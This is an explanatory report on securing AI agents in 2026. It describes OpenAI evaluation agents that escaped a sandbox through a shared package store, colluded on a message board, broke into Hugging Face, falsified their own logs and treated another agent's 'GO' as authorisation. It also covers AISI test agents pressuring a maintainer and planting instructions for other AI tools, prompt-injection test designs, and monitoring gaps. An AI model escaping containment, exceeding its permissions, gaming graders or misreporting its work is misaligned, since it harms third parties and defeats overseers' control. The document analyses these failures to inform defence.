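OpenClaw, an open-source assistant by the programmer Peter Steinberger, had far fewer of these limits when it became very popular in January 2026. People run it on their own computer or a rented server and give it instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. It can run commands, control a browser and read files. In early 2026, it did all this by default with its user's access and no sandbox.

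On January 31, 2026, Censys, a company that scans the internet, counted 21,639 OpenClaw installations that anyone online could reach. Many still required an access token, but a flaw disclosed around the same time, CVE-2026-25253, let an attacker steal that token if the user clicked a malicious link. The attack worked even on installations that were not reachable from the internet, because the user's own browser made the connection.

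The project fixed the flaw in version 2026.1.29. In February it began scanning the add-ons in its public marketplace, after Koi Security found 341 malicious ones among 2,857. These measures addressed specific routes of attack, but an attacker who hijacks an agent with its owner's full access still gains that access, and an assistant that reads messages and web pages gives attackers many chances to try.

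### Separate permissions for each agent

A sandbox normally applies one set of limits to everything an agent does, including any subagents it starts. Bouras and colleagues describe an attack that these limits cannot stop. A developer asks for some failing tests to be fixed. One agent coordinates the work, a second runs the tests and a third edits the code. An attacker has tampered with a test file so that it prints an official-looking notice that a signing key has changed, with a new key to put in the source code. The attacker knows the new key and could use it to forge logins. The sandbox has to allow edits to source code because fixing the tests requires them.

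Their harness, CapScope, gives each agent its own permissions. Before any agent opens a file, a model uses only the user's request and the project's file names to predict what access the task needs. Ordinary code turns this prediction into a limit that later text cannot raise. Each subagent gets part of the access this limit allows. The subagent that runs the tests can read files and run the test program but cannot write to files, so the harness blocks its attempt to change the key.

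Bouras and colleagues tested this on five small Python projects with one bug each. They planted the same injection in one of five places: the project's README, an instruction file called AGENTS.md that agents load automatically, a skill file (a reusable set of instructions), a comment in the code, or the output of the tests. The injection was an instruction to do something plausible that the repair did not need, such as running a utility or writing to a file. They tried each combination of project and location three times under each of four sets of permissions, for a total of 300 runs, all using the model qwen3.5-flash.

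| Permissions | Attack carried out | Bug repaired | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One policy written for the task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The fixed list made almost no difference because none of the actions the attacker wanted looked dangerous. Under CapScope, the model still attempted the attacker's action in 34 runs, so the protection came from the check rather than the model's caution. The three successful attacks all came through AGENTS.md. Bouras and colleagues explain that a subagent can receive broader access than it needs and that injected text can influence which permissions the coordinating agent requests for it.

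Agents took more than twice as long with CapScope as with no restrictions, partly because they kept retrying actions it had denied. CapScope also blocked some legitimate work. In two of the seven failed repairs, the initial prediction had left out permission to edit the code. In two others, the agent running the tests found the right fix but could not apply it, and no agent passed it to the one that could. The remaining three had working code but ran out of time.

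The test covered only five small bugs and one model, and large changes to a codebase would be harder to predict from file names. The injections were also fixed in advance, but an attacker who knew about CapScope would target the agent that is allowed to edit.

### Harm through access the task needs

If that agent reads the false note about the signing key, CapScope lets it make the change. A sandbox also allows the change, because a coding agent must be able to edit the project to be useful. The altered code then leaves the sandbox when the developer runs it or a colleague merges it into the product. Even permission to run tests is broad, because the test program executes whatever code the project contains.

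A coding agent can cause damage without an attacker. Anthropic describes a long internal session in which Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods, the units that run software on a computing cluster. It also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran. A sandbox that gave the agent access to the cluster for its work would not have blocked them.

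Developers depend on being able to notice and undo harm of this kind. Codex makes a project's version history read-only inside the sandbox, and OpenAI advises committing work often and reviewing the agent's changes like anyone else's. OpenAI (2026) also logs its own staff's Codex sessions, recording requests, approvals and blocked connections. When a security alert goes off, a second AI agent reads these logs to help OpenAI's security team work out whether Codex was following instructions, making a mistake or doing something worse.

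## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

Between July 11 and July 13, 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had told the agents to do this, and OpenAI meant to keep them in a sandbox without internet access, but they had found ways out. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported the break-in on July 16 without identifying the attacker. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said its models had done it.

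Two longer accounts followed on August 26: a technical report from OpenAI and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two people to OpenAI's offices for six days, along with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research. OpenAI defined the period they could investigate and could remove non-public details from their text. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits. It used them to have GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, analyse some 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. METR says the model made mistakes and that the investigators can't rule out deliberate deception.

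### The evaluation and its sandbox

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it broke in. OpenAI runs such tests before releasing a model to learn how well it can hack and which safeguards it needs. To measure the agents' maximum capability, OpenAI turned off the classifiers that block this kind of work in its products and let some agents reason far more than customers can.

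Each agent had its own container with no direct internet connection. It could install software from OpenAI's internal copy of Artifactory, a package store made by JFrog. Agents were not meant to communicate with each other. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

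Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident. An agent that can't solve its task as intended and has a large budget left has a strong reason to look for another way.

### Warnings from May to July

The agents had started communicating months earlier, during training. On May 12 one of them left a note in the package store asking other agents for a missing file. By May 26 agents had used the store to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed some of this activity around that time. On June 26 agents gained administrator control of the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the store as a message board, but advised that it did not need to be stopped.

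On July 4 the agents' traffic brought the store down. The security team found the break-in, rebuilt the store and blocked the route the agents had used, and evaluations resumed on July 7. According to OpenAI, the people leading the response did not realise how significant the agents' communication was. Agents were back on the internet within about a day, because the repair had closed one route but left them a shared service that could still reach it. The Australian guidance on secure design warns against this kind of patching.

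### From a message board to Hugging Face

Late on July 8, an agent with an impossible task posted a request for help on a new message board in the rebuilt store. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined. METR found that by July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack.

On July 10 one agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed online, and shared them. Early the next morning the same agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose private files, and that afternoon another agent ran its own commands there. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board joined in. Within 13 hours of running code on a single server, agents had administrator-level access to several of Hugging Face's computing clusters. OpenAI says the agents ran code on 41 servers, downloaded four private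 code repositories, and took credentials for databases, messaging and the company's private network. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets.

A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on July 12, and METR couldn't establish why. Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts, and locked out the remaining agents on July 13. Its investigators then tried to analyse more than 17,000 logged events with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests for containing real attack code. The investigators used an open-weight model on their own machines instead.

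OpenAI had still not noticed when some agents turned back to its internal systems. On July 19, unusual activity there set off an alert. The next day OpenAI's investigators found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. OpenAI says the agents did not affect its customers' data.

### What the agents were after

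In July OpenAI said its models had broken into Hugging Face to get test solutions from its database. But METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked.

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents could work out the correct flag for any task from public material. But the published description of ExploitGym led them to believe that a scorer would also read their transcripts and fail them unless they had used the intended flaw. They hoped that records of other test runs on Hugging Face would show them how to fool the scorer. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 gave access to the scorer or information about it as a reason. This was the main motive for about 60, while about 30 mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. The exact split is uncertain because a model sorted the motives, METR had no time to check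 the results carefully, and the two motives overlap.

OpenAI's version of the test did not make the second check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the attack did not raise their scores.

The agents' written reasoning shows that many knew Hugging Face was off limits. One noted that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra". A few refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it would be social engineering, but most carried on. METR's search found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none in which an agent tried to.

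### The design principles behind each failure

OpenAI's agents had no direct outbound connection, but they could use a package store that had one. When the store fetched something from outside at an agent's request, it acted as a confused deputy, much like the Teams service in EchoLeak. Least privilege would have called for a store that had no outside connection and was stocked in advance with approved packages. In practice, the store also controlled what crossed the boundary. Anderson wanted any component with that role to be small enough to test completely, but the store was a large commercial product with several flaws its maker didn't know about.

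Separation between agents failed at the same place, because their containers were separate but they all shared the store. METR understands that the product was not designed to keep its users' activity apart. Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles, *least common mechanism*, tells designers to share as little as possible between users, because anything shared can carry information from one to another. OpenAI could have given each agent a temporary copy of the store, though doing so for tens of thousands of agents would have added cost.

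The grading system was also weak because anyone could derive the flags, which were its answer key, from public material. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those METR examined, agents also made the log of their own behaviour show a false command or result. All the cases METR found were small experiments, and it found no successful attempt to rewrite earlier entries. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the false results in the transcripts it gave METR, unless graders and monitors use some other record. Agents should not be able to alter the evidence used to judge them.

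OpenAI already had monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It ran them on most of its internal coding agents but not on these evaluations. According to OpenAI, its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved those monitors using what it had learned from this incident, so the result may overstate how well they would detect a new attack.

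Alerts went off, but people were slow to stop the agents. On June 27 they let the run continue. On July 19 responders began stopping the runs at 17:37 UTC, after an alert at 12:03. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets and gained root access to the machine running one of their containers, according to OpenAI's timeline. A fail-safe default would have paused the run at the first serious alert and required someone to justify restarting it.

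### A threat without an outside attacker

OpenAI's original instructions told each agent to use the intended flaw and nothing else. EchoLeak began with a stranger's email, but no outsider had planted instructions when the first of these agents broke out, as with the agent told to maximise uptime. A defence that only separates trusted from untrusted text would therefore not have stopped them. Instruction-hierarchy training would not obviously have helped either, since the agents understood the user's limits and went past them.

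Recording where messages came from would have mattered more once the board existed. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. It treated the message as authorisation, although the sender had no authority to give it. A harness that tracked the source of such messages could have refused actions based on them. This would have slowed recruitment, but when METR sorted the 100 decisions to join, it attributed only 25 to a direct assignment from another agent.

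The tendency seems to have come partly from training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into the environment that held the original, copied the code and received a high reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the research model's training runs. Every copy of a model trained this way has the same tendency, whereas a prompt injection affects only the agents that read it.

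Designers also have to account for the number of agents. Attack success rates describe attempts by attackers who may never learn from each other. In this break-in, tens of thousands of agents were searching, and once one found a way through, the others could use it. Some gave up their chance of finishing their own task to run experiments for the group. A sandbox facing this kind of search needs several independent barriers, because the agents are likely to find a single overlooked flaw.

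Customers' agents normally run with more protection than these agents had. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that its production instructions and harness could cut agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The second model that OpenAI uses to review agents' actions would also have flagged most of the dangerous ones in the runs tested. These results are encouraging, but in Codex the reviewer checks only requests to go beyond the sandbox, and the agents in the incident got out through a service that the sandbox allowed.

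### The UK institute's test and Claude Mythos

OpenAI described the incident in its technical report as an "outlier scenario" caused by a rare combination of events, but a second case within two weeks makes that harder to accept. On July 28, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations had targeted real people and organisations. It published its account on August 4, according to Stratfor's *Cyber* (2026).

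AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took 19 actions outside the test's scope. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Most were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, so the count is weak evidence of how often a model would do this. That agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, then invented several identities to pressure its maintainer into approving the change. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

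AISI had deliberately given these agents open internet access, so they did not escape from anything. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and had not told the agents to avoid social engineering. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible without going out of bounds, but agents also misbehaved in runs where the instructions were sound. AISI can't yet say when the agents understood that their targets were real. Its staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the activity had begun three days earlier, and the evaluation had no live monitoring.

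One agent also planted instructions where it expected other people's AI coding tools to read them. So an agent that no outsider has attacked can become the attacker in a prompt injection. A company that defends only against prompt injection, or only against agents that misbehave without being attacked, may face the other threat from somebody else's agent.

Newer models appear less inclined to do such things. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic tested the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox in November 2026. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Because the weaknesses were already there, the test measures how often a model exploits them, rather than how well it can create them. If the rate carried over to a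 batch of 10,000 agents, about 310 would still go outside the sandbox. At OpenAI, one agent's discovery was enough to draw in hundreds of agents.

The model may also behave better because it suspects a test. Anthropic says the model voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in a separate UK government test, a pre-release version considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The fall from 39% may still be real, but a designer would be unwise to relax a sandbox because of that fall.

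### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on July 20 and soon removed the package store from the research environment where these agents ran. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the research model. It now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network control, with no internet access except a cached service for particular tasks. These measures address the outbound route directly, so containment no longer depends on one product being free of flaws.

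OpenAI also requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluation. For the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. This is close to a fail-safe default, but a person still has to act. In August, automatic shutdown for severe cases was still a goal, and OpenAI was still developing its company-wide tool for halting evaluations. The monitoring also works best on models that reason as openly as those in the break-in did.

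OpenAI's new training rewards agents for stopping when a task is broken and teaches them to distrust unauthorised instructions. The company paused some training to make these changes, and its largest planned training run was still on hold on August 26. OpenAI says the cost and delay to its research are significant.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, had called for $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence and for the release of the attack's details, as ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports. OpenAI's technical report and METR's access to unredacted transcripts partly met his request for details.

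### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reports in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). METR's investigation does not settle that claim because it did not cover whether the safeguards were adequate.

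In August, before the suit, OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" and said that it "should never have occurred". It acknowledged that protections used in its products were not running and that some early signals should have led to a faster response. It pointed to previously unknown software flaws and the unusual combination of circumstances when addressing whether anyone could have foreseen the attack.

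Its own timeline is probably the best evidence on that question, because it shows that the warnings of May and June came before the evaluations restarted. On May 26, agents used strangers' exposed credentials to write to Hugging Face, though it is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI knew this before the July investigation.

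## Government guidance and law on secure agents

On May 1, 2026, ten weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, CISA (2026) announced *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance from six government agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. It covers several of the weaknesses involved in the break-in, including excessive access and poor separation between agents. CISA wrote it with the Australian Cyber Security Centre, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity centres of Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The guidance is voluntary and is meant for anyone who builds, sells or runs agents.

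### Five groups of risk

The agencies sort the risks into five groups and illustrate each with an invented scenario.

*Privilege risks* arise when an agent has more access than its job needs, such as a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings, or when an attacker uses stolen keys to impersonate an agent.

*Design and configuration risks* come from how an organisation sets up an agent. In the agencies' example, a customer support agent checks permissions only when it starts up. An attacker later takes over its scheduling component, uses the old approval to reach customers' accounts, and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

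*Behaviour risks* include an agent disabling security updates to maximise uptime. In another example, an insider asks an update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, although the insider has no right to delete logs.

*Structural risks* spread through connected agents. For example, a small fault makes several agents keep replanning and handing each other vague subtasks until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then invent results that others accept as true, and one picks a malicious tool.

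*Accountability risks* make errors hard to trace afterwards. If a chain of agents approves a wrong payment and each agent keeps only part of the record, nobody can tell which one caused the error.

The groups overlap a good deal. For example, the update agent could delete the logs only because it used its own permissions on behalf of someone who lacked them, so that case would also fit under privilege.

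### The procurement agent

In the longest privilege scenario, an agent approves purchases and writes to suppliers. To reduce friction, its owner gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in its workflow and uses carefully written requests to get the agent to change contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, and the changes and payments appear in the logs as a trusted agent's normal activity.

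The agencies list their controls in later chapters, without tying them to this scenario. These are the ones that fit each failure:

| Failure | Recommended control |
|---|---|
| Broad access to money, email and contracts | Minimum access for each task, with separate roles for reading and acting |
| Permissions checked only at deployment | A central policy check on every request |
| A compromised minor tool | An approved list of tools and versions, verified regularly |
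| Requests that exceed the requester's own rights | A check of the caller's identity against permitted groups |
| Other agents trust the output | Confirmation of critical facts from several sources |
| Contract changes and payments without an alert | Human approval before high-impact actions |
| Logs that look legitimate | Independent monitoring, and a record of what each tool returned |

Some of these controls would help more than others. The approved list offers little protection if an attacker takes over a tool already on it, which is roughly what happened to users of postmark-mcp.

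The agencies also emphasize cryptographic identity. They want each agent to have its own keys, prove who it is on every connection and sign its commands. This stops impostors, but in the procurement case the real agent sends the payment order with its real key, so every signature is valid. A valid signature doesn't show whose wishes the agent was carrying out, which is the issue in a confused deputy problem.

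Least privilege and human approval would provide most of the protection here. If the agent can only draft payments, and a separate system releases them once a person agrees, the attacker can produce only a draft. The approver also needs information that the agent did not write, such as the supplier's bank details from the company's own register, because otherwise they may approve the attacker's version.

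### "Low-risk and non-sensitive tasks"

The agencies' most restrictive advice is to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They also suggest considering alternatives, including dropping a low-value process. Yet their introduction describes agents as increasingly operating in critical infrastructure and defence, where they "support mission-critical capabilities". Neither those uses nor the procurement agent would count as low-risk and non-sensitive.

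Businesses are moving in the other direction. TechInformed cites a prediction by the research firm Gartner that up to 40% of enterprise applications would include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5% in 2025. The prediction does not show how sensitive those tasks are, so existing uses are better evidence. Microsoft sells Copilot to search employees' mail and files, and Anthropic's staff gave Claude access to a cluster running training jobs, both of which the advice would rule out if followed strictly.

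The agencies never define "low-risk". They tell each organisation to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. This is a reasonable start, but it lets whoever wants to deploy the agent set the threshold. The lethal trifecta is a cruder test but easier to apply, since a designer can usually tell from a diagram whether an agent has all three elements.

The agencies evidently expect some organisations to go further than they advise, because they include controls for high-stakes actions, such as approval by several agents and a person. The restriction is defensible as a temporary measure until security methods mature. But an organisation that has already decided to ignore it needs to know which controls matter most, and the document gives little help with that.

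### Firm limits and hopeful ones

The document contains more than 100 recommended practices. It puts system-level and model-level defences in the same lists, although they offer very different protection.

| Purpose | Enforceable by ordinary code | Dependent on a model's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting hostile text | Explicit limits on what the agent's plan can include | Instruction hierarchy, adversarial training, most injection filters |
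| Choosing tools | An approved list of tools and versions | Tool descriptions without persuasive wording |
| Preventing forbidden actions | Deny lists and policies on tool calls | Written "do-not-do" rules, a second agent that checks each task |
| Catching errors | A way to return to a known good version | Redundant agents that check each other |
| Protecting records | No write access to logs | Comparing an agent's stated intentions with its behaviour |

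For prompt injection, the agencies rely mostly on the defences in the right-hand column. Nasr and colleagues had already broken these kinds of defences in 2025. The explicit limits on planning come close to CaMeL's fixed program, but the list has no equivalent of CaMeL's check on where the recipient's address came from. The agencies want agents to "consider the trust level of data sources when making decisions", but if the model makes that judgement, an attacker can try to manipulate it.

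The agencies do not rank the practices or name a minimum set, so a buyer who can afford only some of them has to guess which to choose. They also do not specify how well each practice must work. A vendor could claim to have integrated "prompt injection filters" whether it had one mediocre filter or one that had survived months of adaptive attacks. The structural measures are often easier to check. For example, an auditor can test whether an agent has write access to its logs by having it try to write to them.

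The agencies acknowledge part of this problem, writing that gaps in current evaluation methods make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible", and they call for better methods. They also advise companies to manage agents within their existing security frameworks instead of building a separate discipline. This is probably their most useful advice for an ordinary company, which already has people who grant access, review logs and respond to incidents. Those people can start with the agent's account.

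### Britain's advice after the summer's incidents

Greenberg's *NCSC Releases New Guidance on Secure Agentic AI Deployment* quotes Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as saying that an agent isn't ready to deploy if its owner cannot understand, monitor or contain what it does. The centre later added interim advice on August 20, 2026, after several incidents in which AI models had acted without authorisation. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports that the centre is preparing formal guidance with partners.

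The August advice is shorter than the Five Eyes document and clearer about priorities. Mascellino (2026) reports in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* that the centre advises organisations first to ask how much autonomy a system needs, then work out what could go wrong with its prompts, tools and networks. They should not rely solely on safeguards built into the model or the agent framework. For riskier uses, they should run the agent in a strong sandbox and block network connections by default where possible.

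Where the agent needs a connection, the centre suggests an allow list or a service-aware proxy, a relay that can interpret requests to a particular service. Such a proxy could allow uploads to the company's own GitHub repositories and block uploads to any others, which Claude Code's default proxy cannot do.

The centre also warns that agents may find weaknesses in the controls around them. It therefore recommends running agents separately from their supporting infrastructure and from the service that runs the model. OpenAI's package store was part of this supporting infrastructure, and its agents used it to make contact with each other and to get out of the environment where they ran.

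Owners should also be able to halt an agent immediately, if necessary by cutting its connection to the model. An agent cannot choose its next action without the model, so cutting the connection works even if nobody knows which machines the agent has reached. Programs it has already started may keep running, which is why the centre also mentions restricting network access.

### Ten practices for agents that act on their own

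Two months later, the US agencies NIST (the National Institute of Standards and Technology), NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for the companies that train and test the most capable agents. The document uses "super intelligence", or SI, the US government's new term for AI.

Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that over the summer OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies said their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations and websites. Many of the companies' researchers thought hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes were possible. That is a guess, but the companies could hardly rule it out with the monitoring they had.

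The practices cover "SI control incidents", in which an agent breaks its operator's limits by taking significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker directed. A footnote excludes actions caused by prompt injection, because the agent was following someone's instructions. The agencies treat near-misses separately and want companies to set criteria for both incidents and near-misses. The ten practices fall into five stages, each of which can be tested against the July break-in.

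| Stage | Practices | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Technical controls; staff readiness | One shared store connected the agents to each other and to the internet |
| Detect | Monitoring; checking and securing the monitors | Monitors of written reasoning were not running on these evaluations |
| Respond | Collecting evidence; shutting activity down | On July 19, responders began stopping runs five and a half hours after the alert |
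| Recover | Verifying containment before resuming | Agents were back online within about a day of the restart |
| Report | Telling affected parties, government and the public | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible |

The detailed controls are based on a stronger assumption about the agent than the May guidance is. Companies should expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities *frequently*. Where possible, they should use infrastructure once and discard it, which would have erased the message board along with the store. They should also watch for ways an agent could copy a model's weights or run a model unmonitored, because an agent that did either could keep working after its owner cut the official connection.

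Johnson reports that the agencies caution against relying only on AI systems to monitor and restrain other AI systems. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that frontier companies relied almost entirely on AI for this because of the volume of data. The agencies also want executives to hear the risks and then take part in decisions to pause or restart a project. In June, OpenAI's staff had let a run continue after an alert.

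Another recommendation is to bring in independent auditors. Critics say Anthropic and OpenAI already rely too heavily on a few small organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why they don't hire established incident response firms. The July case required expertise in both tracing an intruder through a network and explaining why a model intruded. Incident response firms know more about the first but probably less about the second.

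Prompt injection is hard to exclude cleanly in practice. In the UK institute's tests, one agent planted instructions for other people's coding tools. Planting them was a control incident, but a tool that followed them would have suffered an ordinary injection. The NSA (2026) press release makes the distinction less clear by defining a control incident as significant actions with real-world impacts outside the user's intent. That definition would include many injections and leave out an escape that stayed inside the company, even though the practices cover such escapes.

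### The victims of somebody else's agent

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the practices leave victims "dangerously exposed". The objection is reasonable, because the document mainly addresses the organisation whose agents did the damage. Three practices concern reporting, and another control calls for a channel for affected outsiders to send information. But a company in Hugging Face's position has to find the intruder, keep the evidence and replace its credentials, and it may not know that the attacker is an AI agent or whose agent it is.

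Since the practices are voluntary, they don't entitle such a company to be told anything or to see the agents' logs. In July, those logs were the best record of what the agents had taken. A victim that could see only its own servers would have to treat every credential the agents could have reached as stolen.

The guidance is meant for developers, and a developer that contained its agents would have fewer victims. NIST is also working on incidents more broadly. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a May meeting of more than 400 people. Planned work includes updating the agency's general guide to incident response and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. A company attacked by an outside agent may not belong to any of these three groups.

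### NIST's agent standards

NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative is meant to supply some of the precision that the guidance lacks. National Law Review explains that NIST will hold technical meetings and look for gaps in existing standards, then write voluntary guidelines based on what it finds. Industry leads the effort, with NIST coordinating. Voluntary guidelines can become standard practice, particularly if large customers write them into contracts.

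NIST had also asked for comments on securing agents. The Technology Policy Institute's summary of the replies, *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), lists nine industry and advocacy groups that urged NIST to keep its guidance voluntary. One of them, the App Association, warned that rules written for the largest cloud companies would shut out small developers. That worry is reasonable when applied to a list of 100 controls, but it supports a short mandatory minimum as much as it supports voluntary guidance.

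Other replies were more specific. Google wanted benchmarks made for agents, and Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network wanted a public database of AI vulnerabilities, similar to the one that lists EchoLeak. Researchers at Princeton argued that critical infrastructure needs reliability of 99.9% to 99.999%, which means an average of one failure in every 1,000 to 100,000 actions. Buyers could test agents against such a target, at least for accidental errors.

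Government guidance on secure agents is still at an early stage. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published in October 2026, is the second post in a NIST series on how agents identify themselves and obtain permission to act. NIST issued its Cyber AI Profile, a guide to cybersecurity and AI, as a preliminary draft and asked readers how they would use it. Neither document gives auditors a finished test for an agent.

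### What the law requires

Several laws do impose duties, but they divide the field in ways that leave gaps for agents.

| Law | Main security duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | September 11, 2026 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Secure design, secure defaults and updates | December 11, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, largest general-purpose models | Protect the model and its infrastructure; report serious incidents | August 2, 2025 |
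| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Resist tampering and AI-specific attacks | Originally August 2, 2026, for most systems |
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents | January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audits, among other duties | Start of 2027; audits from 2028 |

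The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to making secure by design compulsory. It covers "products with digital elements" sold in the EU, meaning hardware and software that connect to a device or network. From December 2027 a maker will have to assess the risks, limit the ways an attacker can get in, ship the product with secure settings and provide free security updates, normally for at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A maker that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw must already send a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. Microsoft says nobody exploited EchoLeak, so a similar unexploited flaw would not trigger that duty today.

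The Act doesn't mention agents, but its definition clearly covers a coding agent that a customer installs. It also covers cloud services that the maker provides and that the agent needs to function. An assistant that exists only as a website will generally fall outside the Act, although other EU rules cover some cloud providers. Free open-source software that nobody supplies commercially also falls outside it, which probably describes OpenClaw in its early months. The makers of two agents with the same powers can therefore have different legal duties because they deliver them differently.

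The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires products to reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities. If prompt injection counts as one, a literal reading would keep most agents off the European market, because every agent that reads text from strangers is vulnerable to it. Regulators will more likely apply the Act's general standard, a level of security appropriate to the risks, and ask what the maker did to limit the harm. That would favour system-level defences, since a maker can show that a rule restricting payments holds even when the model follows an attacker's instructions.

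The EU AI Act sets two security duties. The first applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models. They must assess and reduce that risk and protect the model and its physical infrastructure. The second covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide on credit. These must withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their behaviour, including data poisoning and inputs designed to cause mistakes. A hiring agent would qualify as high-risk, but an ordinary email agent would not, even if it could read large amounts of private mail. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products.

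The American state laws apply to frontier model developers and mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and protect unreleased model weights from theft, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. According to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (2026), New York's law will allow 72 hours, applies to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, and carries fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier model developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

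None of these state laws specifies how a developer should build a sandbox or restrict an agent's tools. California's definition of a critical incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury, and the break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue over whether a hacking benchmark is such a test. The Cyber Resilience Act would not have helped either, because OpenAI was running those agents in its own evaluation and had not sold them.

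## How much is spent on securing AI, and how far it trails

None of these laws sets a minimum security budget, so each company decides how much to spend on protecting its agents. In August 2026, the research firm Gartner (2026) estimated the year's market for products that protect AI systems themselves at $2.8 billion. In May, Gartner (2026) had forecast total worldwide AI spending of $2.59 trillion. That is about $1.10 on securing AI for every $1,000 spent on AI.

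A ratio that small looks like neglect, but it depends heavily on what each figure includes.

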